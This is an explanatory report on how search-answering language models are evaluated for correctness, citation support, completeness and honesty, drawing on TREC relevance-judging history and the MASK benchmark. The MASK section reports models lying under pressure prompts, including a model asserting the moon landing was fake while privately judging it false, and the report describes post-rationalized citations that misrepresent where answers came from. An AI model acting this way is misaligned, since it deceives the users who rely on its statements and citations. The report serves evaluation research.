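# Evaluating the honesty and source faithfulness of language models used as search systems

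## What it means for a search answer to be honest and faithful to its sources

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. A search-integrated language model also retrieves documents for a query and writes an answer from them, usually with citations. Examples include ChatGPT with web search and AI Overviews, the summaries above the links on Google's results pages. Older search engines returned a ranked list of pages for the user to read. Because the newer systems write an answer from the pages, evaluators have to ask whether the answer is true, whether the cited pages support it, whether the system actually used those pages, and whether the answer sounds more certain than it should.

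Researchers have tested search engines for about six decades, mostly to find out which of several engines does better. Claims about honesty tend to be absolute rates instead. For example, Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reports that one in nine claims in AI Overviews lacks support in the cited sources. That rate depends on who judged, what counted as a claim and which queries were used. Careless choices about these can make a rate wrong even when they would leave a ranking of systems unchanged.

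### From query to cited answer

The first step is deciding whether to search. OpenAI's developer guide, *Web search*, describes search as a tool that the model can use or not, depending on the prompt. If the model searches, it writes its own queries, which may look little like what the user typed. Google's advice to website owners gives the example of a user who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The model may send separate, simultaneous queries about herbicides, removing weeds without chemicals, and preventing them. Google calls this query fan-out.

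Each query returns a set of results. In Amazon's version, each result consists of a title, a web address and a snippet of text, according to AWS's *Web Search* documentation. Some models can also open a page and look for a passage inside it. The retrieved text becomes part of the model's input. If the first results fall short, the model can reword its query and search again. It then writes an answer with citations that point back to the results. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is the general name for giving a model retrieved passages and having it write from them.

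A reader who has only the finished answer cannot tell which sentences came from a retrieved page and which came from the model's training. The citations may also leave out some sources, since OpenAI notes that a model often consults more web addresses than it cites. Developers can request the full list and adjust how much of the retrieved text reaches the model, but the reader sees neither the list nor that setting.

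Ranked lists also shaped what readers saw of the web. *Generative Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2024) traces how results pages grew from a bare list of documents to include snippets, then direct answers and boxes about people and places. But the list put several sources side by side, so a reader could notice when one result contradicted another. *NExT-Search* (2025) identifies this direct comparison as what users lose when a single synthesized answer replaces the list.

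The hidden steps matter because they seem to determine much of what the answer contains. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of the Reddit Answers service, found that repeated queries produced almost the same answer when they retrieved the same sources, and that the answer changed when the sources did. A single answer also doesn't show how much the next one might differ. *Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) examined 60,000 responses and found that two answers to the same prompt named a different first item 32% of the time. Ordinary results pages also vary, but *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) compared Google's links with AI Overviews and its Gemini model on 14,212 queries and found that the generated answers varied more from run to run. In *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, Google warns users that the summaries "can and will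 make mistakes" and advises them to click through to the links.

### Five properties of an answer

Suppose someone asks who first climbed Mount Everest and on what date. The true answer is Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay, on 29 May 1953. The system retrieves two pages, both made up for this example. Page A, from a mountaineering society, has the two names and the right date. Page B, a travel blog, has the same names but gives the date as 2 June 1953, the day of Queen Elizabeth's coronation. The mistake is easy to make because the news broke in London that morning. Here are some answers the system might write.

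| Answer | True? | Does the cited page support it? | Complete? | Does its confidence fit the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hillary and Tenzing, on 29 May 1953." Cites page A. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Arguably; it ignores page B |
| The same sentence. Cites page B. | Yes | Not the date | Yes | Arguably; it ignores the conflict |
| "Hillary and Tenzing, on 2 June 1953." Cites page B. | No | Yes | No, the right date is missing | No |
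| "Edmund Hillary was in the first party to reach the top." Cites page A. | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Hillary and Tenzing, probably on 29 May 1953; a travel blog has 2 June." Cites both. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "The sources do not settle who climbed it first." Cites nothing. | No | No citation | No | No, far too unsure |

*Correctness* is whether a statement is true, and *support* is whether the cited page contains the information in it. The answer with the June date is false, but the cited page supports it, so a check of support alone would pass it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) also points out that a wrong answer can carry a correct citation if the document itself is wrong. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports a similar case, in which researchers posted about a made-up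 concept on sites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools cited the concept within a week, although most of the other topics the researchers tried did not catch on.

Conversely, an answer can give the right date but cite the blog, which gives a different one. A reader who clicks the citation then has a reason to doubt a true sentence. Sometimes the cited page is irrelevant to the claim. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a system names Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites a document about Berlin's nightlife, presumably because the document contains the word "Berlin". Wallat and colleagues use the term "citation correctness" for support, while other writers use "answer faithfulness" for much the same thing.

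The table has no column for *citation faithfulness* because readers cannot judge it from the text alone. Wallat and colleagues define a citation as faithful if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. In the table's first answer, the date of the first ascent will have appeared many times in a large language model's training data. The model could have produced "29 May 1953" from memory and then cited page A because it matched, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. The answer would have the same wording either way, so distinguishing a faithful citation from a post-rationalized one requires an experiment that alters the pages and checks whether the answer changes. No experiment is needed for systems designed to write an answer first and find pages for it afterwards, because their citations cannot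 show where the answer came from.

If a correct citation supports a date on a short web page, it perhaps matters little whether the model actually used that page, since any reader can verify the date. Wallat and colleagues are concerned with harder material, such as legal and medical documents, where support is difficult to check and misplaced trust is harmful. Readers of this material take a citation as a sign that the document shaped the answer, so a post-rationalized citation misleads them.

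*Completeness* is whether the answer contains the facts it should. Evaluators often break a good answer into single facts, called nuggets. The Everest question has three: Hillary, Tenzing and the date. The sentence about Hillary's party contains only one of them, though nothing in it is untrue. Evaluators need to measure completeness alongside the other properties because a system can avoid nearly all errors by writing very little.

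The last property is *confidence that fits the evidence*. The two pages conflict about the date, and the mountaineering society is the better source, so "probably on 29 May" is about right and an unqualified "2 June" is not. Sometimes the best response is abstention, either declining to answer or reporting that the sources do not settle the question. AWS describes this as its system's intended behaviour when the results do not support an answer. But abstention can also be a mistake. Both pages agree on who climbed the mountain, so a system that expresses doubt about that misrepresents its evidence.

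A single answer can be overconfident given its evidence. Calibration is a related idea that describes how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right across many answers. If a well-calibrated system says it is "90% sure" of each of a hundred answers, about ninety of them should be true.

### Honesty, and how MASK separates it from accuracy

Honesty is agreement between what a system asserts and what it believes or has evidence for, and it is distinct from each of the five properties. Someone who repeats the blog's date in good faith is wrong but not dishonest. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a researcher's preview of a replication project, explains that a model can also be dishonest while producing a true sentence, if it does not believe what it asserts.

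Testing for this requires some way to establish what a model believes, which is contested. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a working definition: a model's belief is the answer it consistently gives to a factual question when nothing pushes it towards a falsehood. The full MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) set has 1,500 examples, each centred on a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%).

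The test then gives the model two kinds of prompt in separate conversations. A pressure prompt, written by a person, sets up a realistic situation in which a false statement would serve some purpose, for instance in a press release. Neutral prompts ask directly about the same fact three times, and for yes-or-no propositions two further questions check related details. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, the test treats the model as having no belief about the fact. A second language model, acting as judge, converts each response into a value for the proposition, and a program compares the values. The test counts a statement under pressure as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief, and counts the belief as inaccurate if it contradicts the known answer. A model that wrongly believes the poverty rate was 4%, and still says 4% under pressure, therefore scores as inaccurate but honest.

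Among 27 models from five families, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy rose strongly with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87, on a scale from −1 to 1), while honesty fell (−0.60). Part of the fall occurred because small models more often have no stable belief to contradict. When the researchers excluded items where a model had no stable belief, the negative correlation was weaker but still present. They also asked GPT-4o, after it had answered and with the pressure removed, whether its previous statement had been true. Its replies matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases.

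The absolute figures are harder to interpret. The headline honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so evasions and missing beliefs count the same as honest answers. The lying rate also depends on how many times each prompt is run. GPT-4o lied on 44.5% of examples when Ren and colleagues ran each pressure prompt once, and on 63.0% when they ran it ten times and counted a lie in any of the ten. According to the *MASK* page from Scale Labs, which co-produced the benchmark, contributors wrote the pressure prompts adversarially against seven particular models. Because these prompts were designed to induce lies, the lying rate does not estimate how often a model lies to its ordinary users.

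Scores have risen since, with the best on Scale Labs' leaderboard at about 96%, but not every new model improves on the last. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports a lower honesty rate than for the other Claude models since Claude Mythos Preview. For example, when the system prompt steered it that way, the model wrote that the moon landing was fake. In its reasoning, it labelled the claim false and the request low-harm. MASK cannot really show whether this is lying or playing a part on instruction, because its scenarios build in the intent to mislead and its scoring does not check for that intent separately.

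The most useful part of MASK for search is the roughly 27% of items that skip the neutral questions. In these items, the system prompt contains the relevant facts, so the test can assume the model knows them. A search-integrated language model is always in roughly that position. Its evidence is text that an evaluator can save and compare with the answer, without needing a theory of machine belief.

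This makes part of the job easier, but an answer can now be compared with both the retrieved evidence and the model's belief. Suppose the system retrieves only the travel blog, and the model consistently dates the climb to 29 May when asked neutrally. If it then writes "2 June 1953" and cites the blog, the statement agrees with the evidence but contradicts the belief. "The only page found has 2 June, but the usual date is 29 May" would be honest by both standards. Most tests of search answers compare them only with the evidence, so they can establish that a sentence lacks support but not that it contradicts the model's belief. An ordinary search query, unlike a pressure prompt, also contains no obvious incentive to deceive.

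The other difference is omission. Ren and colleagues deliberately restrict MASK to explicit falsehoods, so it doesn't cover withholding true information. A search answer can mislead without saying anything false if the system retrieves a page that undercuts its conclusion and doesn't mention it. To detect this, an evaluator needs the full list of retrieved pages, not just the citations.

### Precision, recall, tau and kappa

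Four statistics recur in nearly all studies of this subject. Precision and recall come from retrieval. If an engine returns ten pages, six of them relevant, from a collection with twenty relevant pages, its precision is 6/10 and its recall is 6/20. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their statement, and citation recall is the share of statements that have a supporting citation. If an answer has five statements, three of them each supported by one citation, and a fourth citation that doesn't support its statement, its citation precision is 3/4 and its citation recall is 3/5.

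These fractions depend on what evaluators count. Wallat and colleagues discuss an answer to a question about how long a character in the novel *The Choice* spends in a coma. The system attached five citations to the words "novel" and "the choice", which carry almost no information, and none to "three months", the fact the user wanted. Citations on uninformative words can raise an average without helping the user. Evaluators also can't check a citation attached to the single word "tallest" until someone spells out the full claim, that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world. They therefore often split answers into atomic claims, which are single factual statements that make sense alone. How finely they split the answers affects the rate they report.

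Kendall's tau measures agreement between two rankings. Take every possible pair of systems, count the pairs that both rankings put in the same order, subtract the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divide by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1 and exactly reversed rankings give −1. Four models from the results of Ren and colleagues, picked for illustration, show how much can hang on the choice of measure:

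| Model | Honest answers | Lies | Honesty score (100% minus lies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 73.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27.7% | 33.4% | 66.6% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 86.9% |

The tiny Llama model ranks last of the four models in how often they answer honestly but first on the honesty score, because it mostly evades the question or has no stable belief. The two rankings agree on the three pairs of models without Llama and disagree on the three with it, so Kendall's tau is (3 − 3)/6, or zero.

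Tau ignores the size of the scores, which limits its use as evidence for claims about honesty. Suppose one judge finds support for 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the claims of four systems, and a stricter judge finds support for 60%, 50%, 40% and 30%. Tau is a perfect 1 because both judges rank the systems in the same order. Either judge will do for choosing a system, but they disagree by thirty percentage points on how many of each system's claims are supported.

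Cohen's kappa compares two judges item by item and corrects for the agreement expected by chance. If two assessors each mark 90 of the same 100 citations as supporting their statements, and they agree on 85 supporting citations and 5 failures, their agreement is 90%. But two people who each marked 90 of the 100 at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa is the improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement: (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. When most citations are good, chance alone can produce high agreement. Ren and colleagues report 86.4% agreement between their automated pipeline and their own hand labels on 150 examples, but this is a raw percentage, not corrected for chance.

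## How retrieval research tests search engines with human relevance judgments

To compute precision or recall, someone first has to decide which documents are relevant. Retrieval researchers store those decisions in a test collection, which consists of fixed sets of documents and queries and a file of human relevance judgments linking the two. Any search engine can then run the same queries over the same documents, and a program scores its results against the file. The method works better for comparing engines than for measuring how good any one engine is.

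### From Cranfield to TREC

The design goes back to Cyril Cleverdon, a librarian at Cranfield in England. Sanderson (2010), in *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems*, describes an earlier comparison of two library catalogues that had problems because each team made its own relevance judgments, and the two sets were quite different. Cleverdon therefore centralised the judging for his collections. In Cranfield I, he used 1,200 questions to test four ways of indexing 18,000 papers. Each question had one target paper, and a search succeeded if it found that paper.

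For Cranfield II, in the 1960s, Cleverdon cut the collection to 1,400 aeronautics papers and made the judging far more thorough. He asked the researchers behind about 200 recent papers to write down the question their paper addressed and rate each of its references for relevance to that question on a five-point scale. Students then checked every document against every question, and the researchers judged any further candidates the students found. This produced 221 questions with complete judgments.

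Nobody could check a much larger collection this way. In 1975 Karen Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen proposed pooling, in which assessors judge only the documents that a variety of searches return. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which the US standards institute NIST has run since 1992, adopted the idea on a large scale.

In TREC's early years, NIST's assessors wrote about fifty topics a year. A topic is a full statement of what a searcher wants, with a short title, a one-sentence description and a longer narrative. Topic 200, for example, is about how foreign textile imports have affected the US textile industry, which the narrative defines to include dyeing and spinning. Research teams ran the topics through their systems and sent back runs, each listing up to 1,000 documents per topic in ranked order. NIST merged the top 100 documents from each run into a pool and sorted them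 by document number, so that the assessor couldn't tell how highly any system had ranked them. The assessor, usually the person who had written the topic, then read the whole pool and marked each document relevant or not.

In the resulting judgment file, a line such as "1 doc7 1" records that document 7 is relevant to topic 1. Documents outside the pool count as not relevant. Even with pooling, assessors read an average of 1,464 documents per topic in TREC's first eight years. At two judgments a minute, that comes to about 75 working days a year.

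A program then scores each run. One of TREC's main measures is average precision. It takes the precision at the rank of each relevant document, counts zero for any relevant document the system missed, and averages over all the relevant documents:

AP = (1/R) × Σ P(r) × rel(r)

Here R is the number of relevant documents for the topic, P(r) is the precision of the top r results, and rel(r) is 1 if the document at rank r is relevant and 0 if not. A system's mean average precision is the mean of this value over all topics.

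### Two assessors and two systems

Suppose two systems, North and South, each return five documents for one topic. The first assessor marks documents A, B, C, E and G relevant. The second marks A, C, E, I and J. Documents I and J entered the pool through other systems. The assessors agree on only three of the seven documents that either considers relevant.

| System | Results in order | Average precision, first assessor | Average precision, second assessor |
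|---|---|---|---|
| North | A, B, C, D, E | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| South | F, A, G, C, H | 0.38 | 0.20 |

For the first assessor, North has relevant documents at ranks 1, 2, 3 and 5, where its precision is 1, 1, 1 and 4/5. It misses the fifth relevant document, G, so its score is 3.8/5, or 0.76. With the second assessor's judgments, North's score is about 40% lower and South's is almost 50% lower, but North scores higher than South with either assessor. A buyer who required a score of at least 0.5 would accept North on the first assessor's judgments and reject it on the second's.

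If the second assessor had marked F relevant instead of E, South would have won by 0.55 to 0.33. One topic is too few to compare two systems, and the method relies on such reversals mostly cancelling out over many topics.

### Voorhees's test of assessor disagreement

Ellen Voorhees of NIST tested whether differences between assessors' relevance judgments cancel out. Voorhees (1998) reported the first results at a conference, and a longer version followed in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000). The main experiment used 48 topics from TREC-4, the fourth round of the Text REtrieval Conference. Each topic had its original assessor and two secondary assessors, with 14 assessors in all, according to NIST's *Experiment 1*. The secondary assessors judged a sample of each pool, with at most 200 documents that the original assessor had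 marked relevant and 200 marked not relevant.

The assessors disagreed a great deal. Voorhees measured overlap, the number of documents both assessors marked relevant divided by the number at least one marked relevant. For pairs of assessors, overlap was between 0.42 and 0.49, about the same as in the example above.

Voorhees had three sets of judgments for every topic, so she could build an enormous number of judgment files by picking one assessor per topic. She ranked the TREC-4 runs by mean average precision under different combinations and compared the rankings. NIST's *Consistency* reports a mean Kendall's tau of 0.938, which means that about three in every hundred pairs of systems changed places. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, list a lower correlation of 0.890 for Voorhees's work, which would mean five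 or six pairs in a hundred. Both figures are close to 0.9, the level at which Voorhees later suggested treating two rankings as equivalent. In *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, Voorhees adds that the result held for other query sets, measures and groups of assessors, and for judgments made by groups instead of individuals.

Part of the explanation comes from a much smaller study in 1968, in which Michael Lesk and Gerard Salton compared the judgments of people who had written queries with those of subject experts. The assessors disagreed mostly about documents far down the ranking. Top-ranked documents tend to resemble the query closely, which makes them easier to judge, and they also affect the usual measures most.

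This stability has limits. Sanderson describes a later study in which two groups of subject experts produced similar rankings of systems, but judges without subject expertise produced a different one. Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, recalls testing an extreme case in 2001 by drawing "relevant" documents at random from the pool. The best systems then looked as bad as the worst. In TREC-8, an average of 11 systems had retrieved each relevant document, compared with 3 for each nonrelevant one, so a random draw of relevant documents mostly rewards systems for returning what other systems return. The best systems score poorly because they also find documents that others miss. Assessors can therefore disagree a lot without changing the ranking much, but their judgments still have to be competent.

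### Why the scores mean little on their own

NIST's *Cranfield Tradition* says the absolute values of these measures are "not meaningful", and they change when the assessor changes. Comparing scores from two TREC collections is invalid, and even a subset of a collection counts as a different collection.

An experiment at TREC-6 illustrates the last point. Seven teams ran their systems on a 20-gigabyte collection and on a 2-gigabyte subset of it. Every team had higher precision in the top 20 results on the larger collection, by 39% on average, because it had more relevant documents to fill the top ranks. Precision therefore depends on the collection as well as the system. A follow-up analysis found no such increase in mean average precision, so the choice of measure also matters.

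More topics make a comparison more reliable, but an absolute score still depends on the assessor, because a strict assessor's average stays below a lenient one's no matter how many topics they judge. For the same reason, a larger sample would reduce the random error in Petrova's rate for AI Overviews but not its dependence on the judge.

Human disagreement also limits how high a score can sensibly go. Although precision and recall can both reach 100% in theory, NIST suggests that one assessor scored against another's judgments would get only about 65% precision at 65% recall. A system with that score may therefore be doing as well as a person.

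### Unjudged documents and biased pools

Pooling assumes that documents outside the pool are not relevant, which is often untrue. When Donna Harman of NIST had assessors look further down, at ranks 101 to 200, they found 11% more relevant documents for a sample of TREC-2 and 21% more for TREC-3. Harman considered this acceptable for comparing systems, but recall computed from the pool is too high because the count of relevant documents is incomplete.

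For comparisons, a bigger danger is that the missing documents hurt some systems more than others. Voorhees considers bias "much worse than incompleteness" and would prefer a small, fair set of judgments to a large one that might be biased. Systems that didn't contribute to the pool, such as new ones, are most at risk. Nobody has judged the documents that only they retrieve, so they could find excellent documents and get no credit for them.

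In 1998, Justin Zobel tested whether pooled judgments are fair to systems left out of the pool. For each run, he deleted the relevant documents that only that run had found, then scored all the runs again. The rankings changed little, which suggested that they are. Later researchers removed a whole team's contributions at once, because one team's runs tend to resemble each other, and the changes were still small. Removing the documents found only by runs with human help had a larger effect, because people had been good at finding documents that automatic systems missed.

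The problem seems to get worse as the collection grows. Sanderson describes a run that found many relevant documents without using a single word from the topic's title. It got credit for them because it had contributed to the pool, and would otherwise have scored poorly. In a very large collection, documents that repeat the title words can fill the pool and leave no room for less obvious ones. This is a concern for search-integrated language models because their rewritten queries seem likely to find these less obvious documents.

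Attempts to reduce the amount of judging can also introduce bias. At TREC in 2017, a new method steered assessors towards runs that had already produced many relevant documents. Voorhees, in *Building Reusable Test Collections*, checked what would have happened if individual teams had not taken part. One run would have fallen 11 places when ranked by precision in the top ten. In a separate simulation that allowed few judgments, a single run supplied a third of the relevant documents found for one topic.

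### When systems agree with assessors as well as people do

Old collections also become less useful with repeated use. Parry and colleagues repeated Voorhees's experiment on a more recent collection, from the 2019 Deep Learning track, one of TREC's yearly tasks. The collection has 43 queries from Bing search logs and about 8.8 million short passages. Unlike the older collections, it has four grades of relevance and no narratives explaining what the searcher wanted. Researchers have used it so often that new systems may be adapting to its particular judgments.

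Eight retrieval academics did the new judging, two for each query. They judged every passage that the original assessors had considered at least related, and a sample of the rest. With four grades of relevance, overlap was only 0.11 to 0.19 when the comparison included the original assessor. It rose to between 0.45 and 0.48 when the researchers reduced the grades to relevant or not relevant, which is roughly what Voorhees had found.

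The missing narratives seem to explain some of the disagreement. Two assessors interpreted "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", a query about a speech disorder, in different ways, neither of them wrong. One imagined someone who wanted to know how the condition would affect a brother or sister. The other imagined a reader with medical knowledge who wanted only the specific types linked to cerebral palsy, and so rejected nearly everything.

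Even so, the order of the systems was almost as stable as in Voorhees's study. Tau was 0.897 for judgment files that mixed old and new assessors and 0.879 for those with new assessors only. Most systems scored lower under the new judgments, so the ranking was again more stable than the scores.

The instability was concentrated among systems that use large language models or learned from their output. For example, a system that used OpenAI's GPT-4o to reorder the results of BM25, a standard keyword-matching formula, fell significantly in rank under the new judgments. Traditional keyword systems mostly kept their places. Tau can be high across the whole field despite such changes in rank. Sanderson warns that tau tends to be high when the systems' scores are widely spread, and that it gives a swap near the bottom as much weight as one near the top. Someone choosing between the two or three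 best systems needs to know whether the order at the top changed.

Parry and colleagues then scored the new assessors as if they were search systems. They sorted the passages by the new grades, best first, and scored that ordering against the original judgments. They used nDCG@10, which adds up credit for the grades of the top ten results, with less credit for lower positions, and divides the total by the best possible score. Sorting by the average of the two new assessors' grades scored 0.81. The leading systems, including RankZephyr and RankGPT, already scored between 0.78 and 0.80.

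A system at 0.80 therefore agrees with the original assessor about as well as other careful readers do. Above that, a higher score may only mean a closer fit to one person's reading of the queries. Parry and colleagues conclude that a test collection can expire. The limit is approximate, because the 0.81 has a margin of about 0.05 and comes from a small group of academics. It applies only to the top ten results. Within the top 100 judged passages, the averaged assessors recovered 86% of the relevant ones and the tested systems at most 69%, so the collection can still show improvements in recall.

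Soboroff argues that a perfect score means perfect agreement with whoever wrote the relevance judgments, so a system that judged relevance better than the assessor would lose points wherever the two differed. He uses this argument against letting language models write the judgments, but it applies to human assessors too.

### Relevance without truth

In all of these studies, relevance means being about the right subject. TREC's assessors marked a document relevant if any part of it, however small, was relevant. The travel blog that misdated the ascent of Everest would count as relevant to a query about the first ascent, and a system would score better for ranking it highly. William Cooper had objected decades earlier that a document can be on topic without being useful, and that a source's credibility matters too. Test collections largely ignored this objection for many years.

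TREC's main attempt to fix this was the Health Misinformation track, which ran from 2019 to 2022 and was called the Decision Track in its first year. The 2020 questions were about COVID-19, such as whether gargling salt water prevents it (Clarke, Rizvi and colleagues, *Overview of the TREC 2020 Health Misinformation Track*). *Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track* (Clarke, Maistro and Smucker) describes a broader version with 50 questions about treatments and more than a billion web pages. One question was whether to put ice on a burn. The organisers chose the correct answer to each question in advance (no, in this case) and linked to a source for it.

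Assessors first judged whether each document was useful. If it was, they also judged whether it supported or discouraged the treatment and how credible it was. TREC's assessing guidelines (2021) told them not to judge whether the document was correct. A program determined that afterwards by comparing the document's position with the organisers' answer. The guidelines also told assessors to mark a document useful even if they thought it wrong or harmful, because misinformation harms readers when they find it useful.

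The organisers combined the three judgments into a scale from 12 to −3. These are some of its levels:

| Document | Preference value |
|---|---|
| Very useful, correct, excellent credibility | 12 |
| Useful, neutral about the treatment, low credibility | 1 |
| Not useful | 0 |
| Useful, incorrect, low credibility | −1 |
| Useful, incorrect, excellent credibility | −3 |

A useless page ranks above an incorrect one. The most credible incorrect pages get the worst value, presumably because readers are most likely to believe them. Each run then received two scores, one for how closely it matched an ideal ordering of helpful documents and one for how closely it matched an ideal ordering of harmful documents. A good run scores high on the first and low on the second.

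A plain BM25 run scored 0.122 for helpful documents and 0.144 for harmful ones. A run that reordered BM25's results with a language model was better at finding relevant documents, which raised both the helpful score, to 0.195, and the harmful score, to 0.153. Another automatic run, which combined separate models for usefulness, support for the treatment and credibility, improved on both of BM25's scores, with 0.137 for helpful documents and 0.095 for harmful ones.

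The best two runs scored about 0.298 and 0.040, better even than a run in which people had searched for correct documents themselves. But for both runs, a person had reworded each question to match the correct answer before the system ranked anything. The result shows how much a system gains from being given the correct answer, but leaves open whether it could have worked out that answer from the pages. Clarke, Maistro and colleagues report in *Overview of the TREC 2022 Health Misinformation Track* that the track added a task asking systems to predict the answer in 2022, its final year.

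The extra judgments also took time. In 2021 NIST's assessors judged only 35 of the 50 topics, even though the organisers had cut the pool depth to 20. Clarke and colleagues suspect that the finer credibility scale was one reason, along with pages that were hard to read as plain text and a broad definition of usefulness. They left out three more topics because the assessors found no harmful documents for them. The design also needs one agreed answer per question. That works for a question about putting ice on a burn, but it would be hard to apply where experts disagree.

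### What carries over to written answers

Much of the method still applies when a system writes an answer. Evaluators can give every system the same questions, write a narrative describing what the searcher wants, and have several assessors judge a sample to see how much they disagree. Rankings also stayed stable when NIST repeated the stability test on short answers to factual questions. *Compute Correlation among Rankings* reports a mean tau of 0.963 between the rankings produced by different single-judge files. If evaluators can see the list of pages a system retrieved, they can score that list as an ordinary run. They can also judge usefulness, correctness and credibility separately, and count harm separately from help, as in the Health Misinformation track.

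Reusing the judgments is much harder with language models' answers. One assessor's decision about a document can serve hundreds of later experiments because the text is the same whichever system returns it. Two language models will almost never write the same answer, and one model may write a different answer the next day, so earlier judgments don't cover the new text. The old rule for unjudged documents would give every new answer a zero, and Zobel's test of deleting unique contributions would delete everything. Live web search makes reuse harder still, because the documents no longer stay fixed.

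Assessors could judge every new answer, but each new system would then require another round of paid work. Another option is to write a reference answer and count the words that a system's answer shares with it. Soboroff notes that one such measure, ROUGE, worked well for summaries assembled from sentences in the source documents, but less well once systems chose their own words. Two answers can also share most of their words but disagree on an important date. The approach closest to a reusable judgment file is to list the facts a good answer should contain, called nuggets, and have assessors look for them in each system's answer, however they are worded.

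## How TREC judged short answers from 1999 to 2007

From 1999 to 2007, TREC ran a question answering track that asked systems for the answer itself instead of a list of documents. Most answers were short, often just a name or a date, and had to come from a fixed collection of news articles. In judging these answers, the organisers ran into problems that evaluators of cited answers still face, such as true answers whose sources don't support them.

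### Why every answer needed a document

NIST's *Overview* describes the 1999 track as the first large-scale evaluation of systems that answer questions on any subject. For each question, a system returned up to five snippets, each paired with a document meant to support it. Assessors marked each pair correct or incorrect, and the most accurate systems found a correct response for more than two-thirds of the questions.

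In 2000 the track switched to questions from actual users, according to NIST's *Proceedings* for that year. It also added a third label, "unsupported". NIST's *Question Answering Collections* defines this as a string that contains a correct response, but whose accompanying document does not let a reader recognise that the response is correct.

In 2002 TREC added a fourth label, "inexact", and from then on a system had to return only the answer. The year before, assessors had accepted some very poor snippets. One question asked which US river is known as the Big Muddy, and assessors marked "Known; Mississippi; US,; Minnesota;Gulf Mexico" as correct.

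*Evaluation of Resources for Question Answering Evaluation* (Lin, 2005) gives an example of an unsupported answer to the question "Who was the first black heavyweight champion?" The other rows of this table are made up to show the remaining labels.

| Answer | What the document says | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Jack Johnson | Johnson was the first black heavyweight champion | Correct |
| Jack Johnson | Joe Louis was the first African-American heavyweight since Johnson to get close to the crown | Unsupported |
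| Jack Johnson, who won in 1908 | Johnson became the first black heavyweight champion in 1908 | Inexact |
| Joe Louis | Louis was heavyweight champion | Wrong |

The unsupported answer is true, but someone who read only the article about Louis could not tell whether Johnson was the first black champion or a later one.

By contrast, a false answer could pass if its document supported it, so TREC's accuracy scores measure support more than truth. According to NIST's *TREC-9 Track Evaluation*, assessors in 2000 accepted an answer that its document supported "even if document is wrong". Under this rule, the wrong date for the ascent of Everest would have counted as correct with a citation to the travel blog. Lin notes that the news collection contained at least two heights for Everest, from different surveys, and that assessors would have accepted either.

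From 2000, NIST reported a strict score, which counted unsupported answers as wrong, and a lenient score, which counted them as right. The gap could be large for systems that found an answer on the web and then looked for a document in the news collection to support it. Lin, who helped build one such system, reports that it could not find a supporting document for about a quarter of its otherwise correct answers. If 100 of its answers are right and only 75 have support, the lenient score is a third higher than the strict one.

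The effect on rankings was less consistent. Lin rescored the runs automatically and compared the resulting rankings with the official ones. For 2003, Kendall's tau was 0.883 when an answer needed a known supporting document and 0.807 when the document didn't matter. For 2002, the figures were almost the same, at 0.817 and 0.820.

Finding an answer first and then looking for a document to support it is also an early form of what Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. Voorhees notes in *Evaluating the Evaluation* that some of the 2002 systems got their answers primarily from the web. Assessors checked only whether the document supported the answer, so they would mark such a system's answer "unsupported" if it failed to find a good source afterwards, but would not detect the post-rationalization if it succeeded.

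Assessors often disagreed about the labels. In 2002, three assessors judged each of 15,948 pairs of answers and documents. They disagreed on only 11.8% of the pairs, largely because most were plainly wrong. They disagreed on about half of the 3,725 pairs that at least one assessor did not mark wrong. Many disagreements were about exactness, such as whether "Kidman" was enough for a question about Tom Cruise's wife. In 296 cases, one assessor marked a pair right and another marked it unsupported.

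As with relevance judgments, these differences had little effect on the order of the systems. When Voorhees ranked the runs by the number of correct answers, the rankings based on different sets of judgments had an average tau of 0.945.

### Questions with no answer in the collection

Until 2001 every question had an answer somewhere in the collection. According to NIST's *Proceedings* for 2001, some questions that year might have no answer there, and a system could respond "NIL" if it found none. NIL was the right response to 49 questions in 2001, as NIST's *Main Task* (2002) records, and to 46 of the 500 questions in 2002.

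Systems handled these questions badly, and in 2002 only the top-scoring run was good at recognising them. Many systems also used NIL to mean that they couldn't find an answer, not that they had good reason to think none existed. A language model's report that it found no reliable sources is ambiguous in the same way, because the model may have searched poorly.

Voorhees's *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track* reports each run's accuracy and its precision and recall on NIL responses. The counts below follow from those figures. The test had 230 factual questions, and NIL was the correct answer to 22 of them.

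| Group | Accuracy | NIL responses | Correct NILs | Other answers | Correct among them | Faulty answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language Computer Corp. | 77.0% | 14 | 12 | 216 | 165 | 51 |
| University of Wales, Bangor | 64.3% | 77 | 19 | 153 | 129 | 24 |
| National University of Singapore | 62.6% | 18 | 6 | 212 | 138 | 74 |
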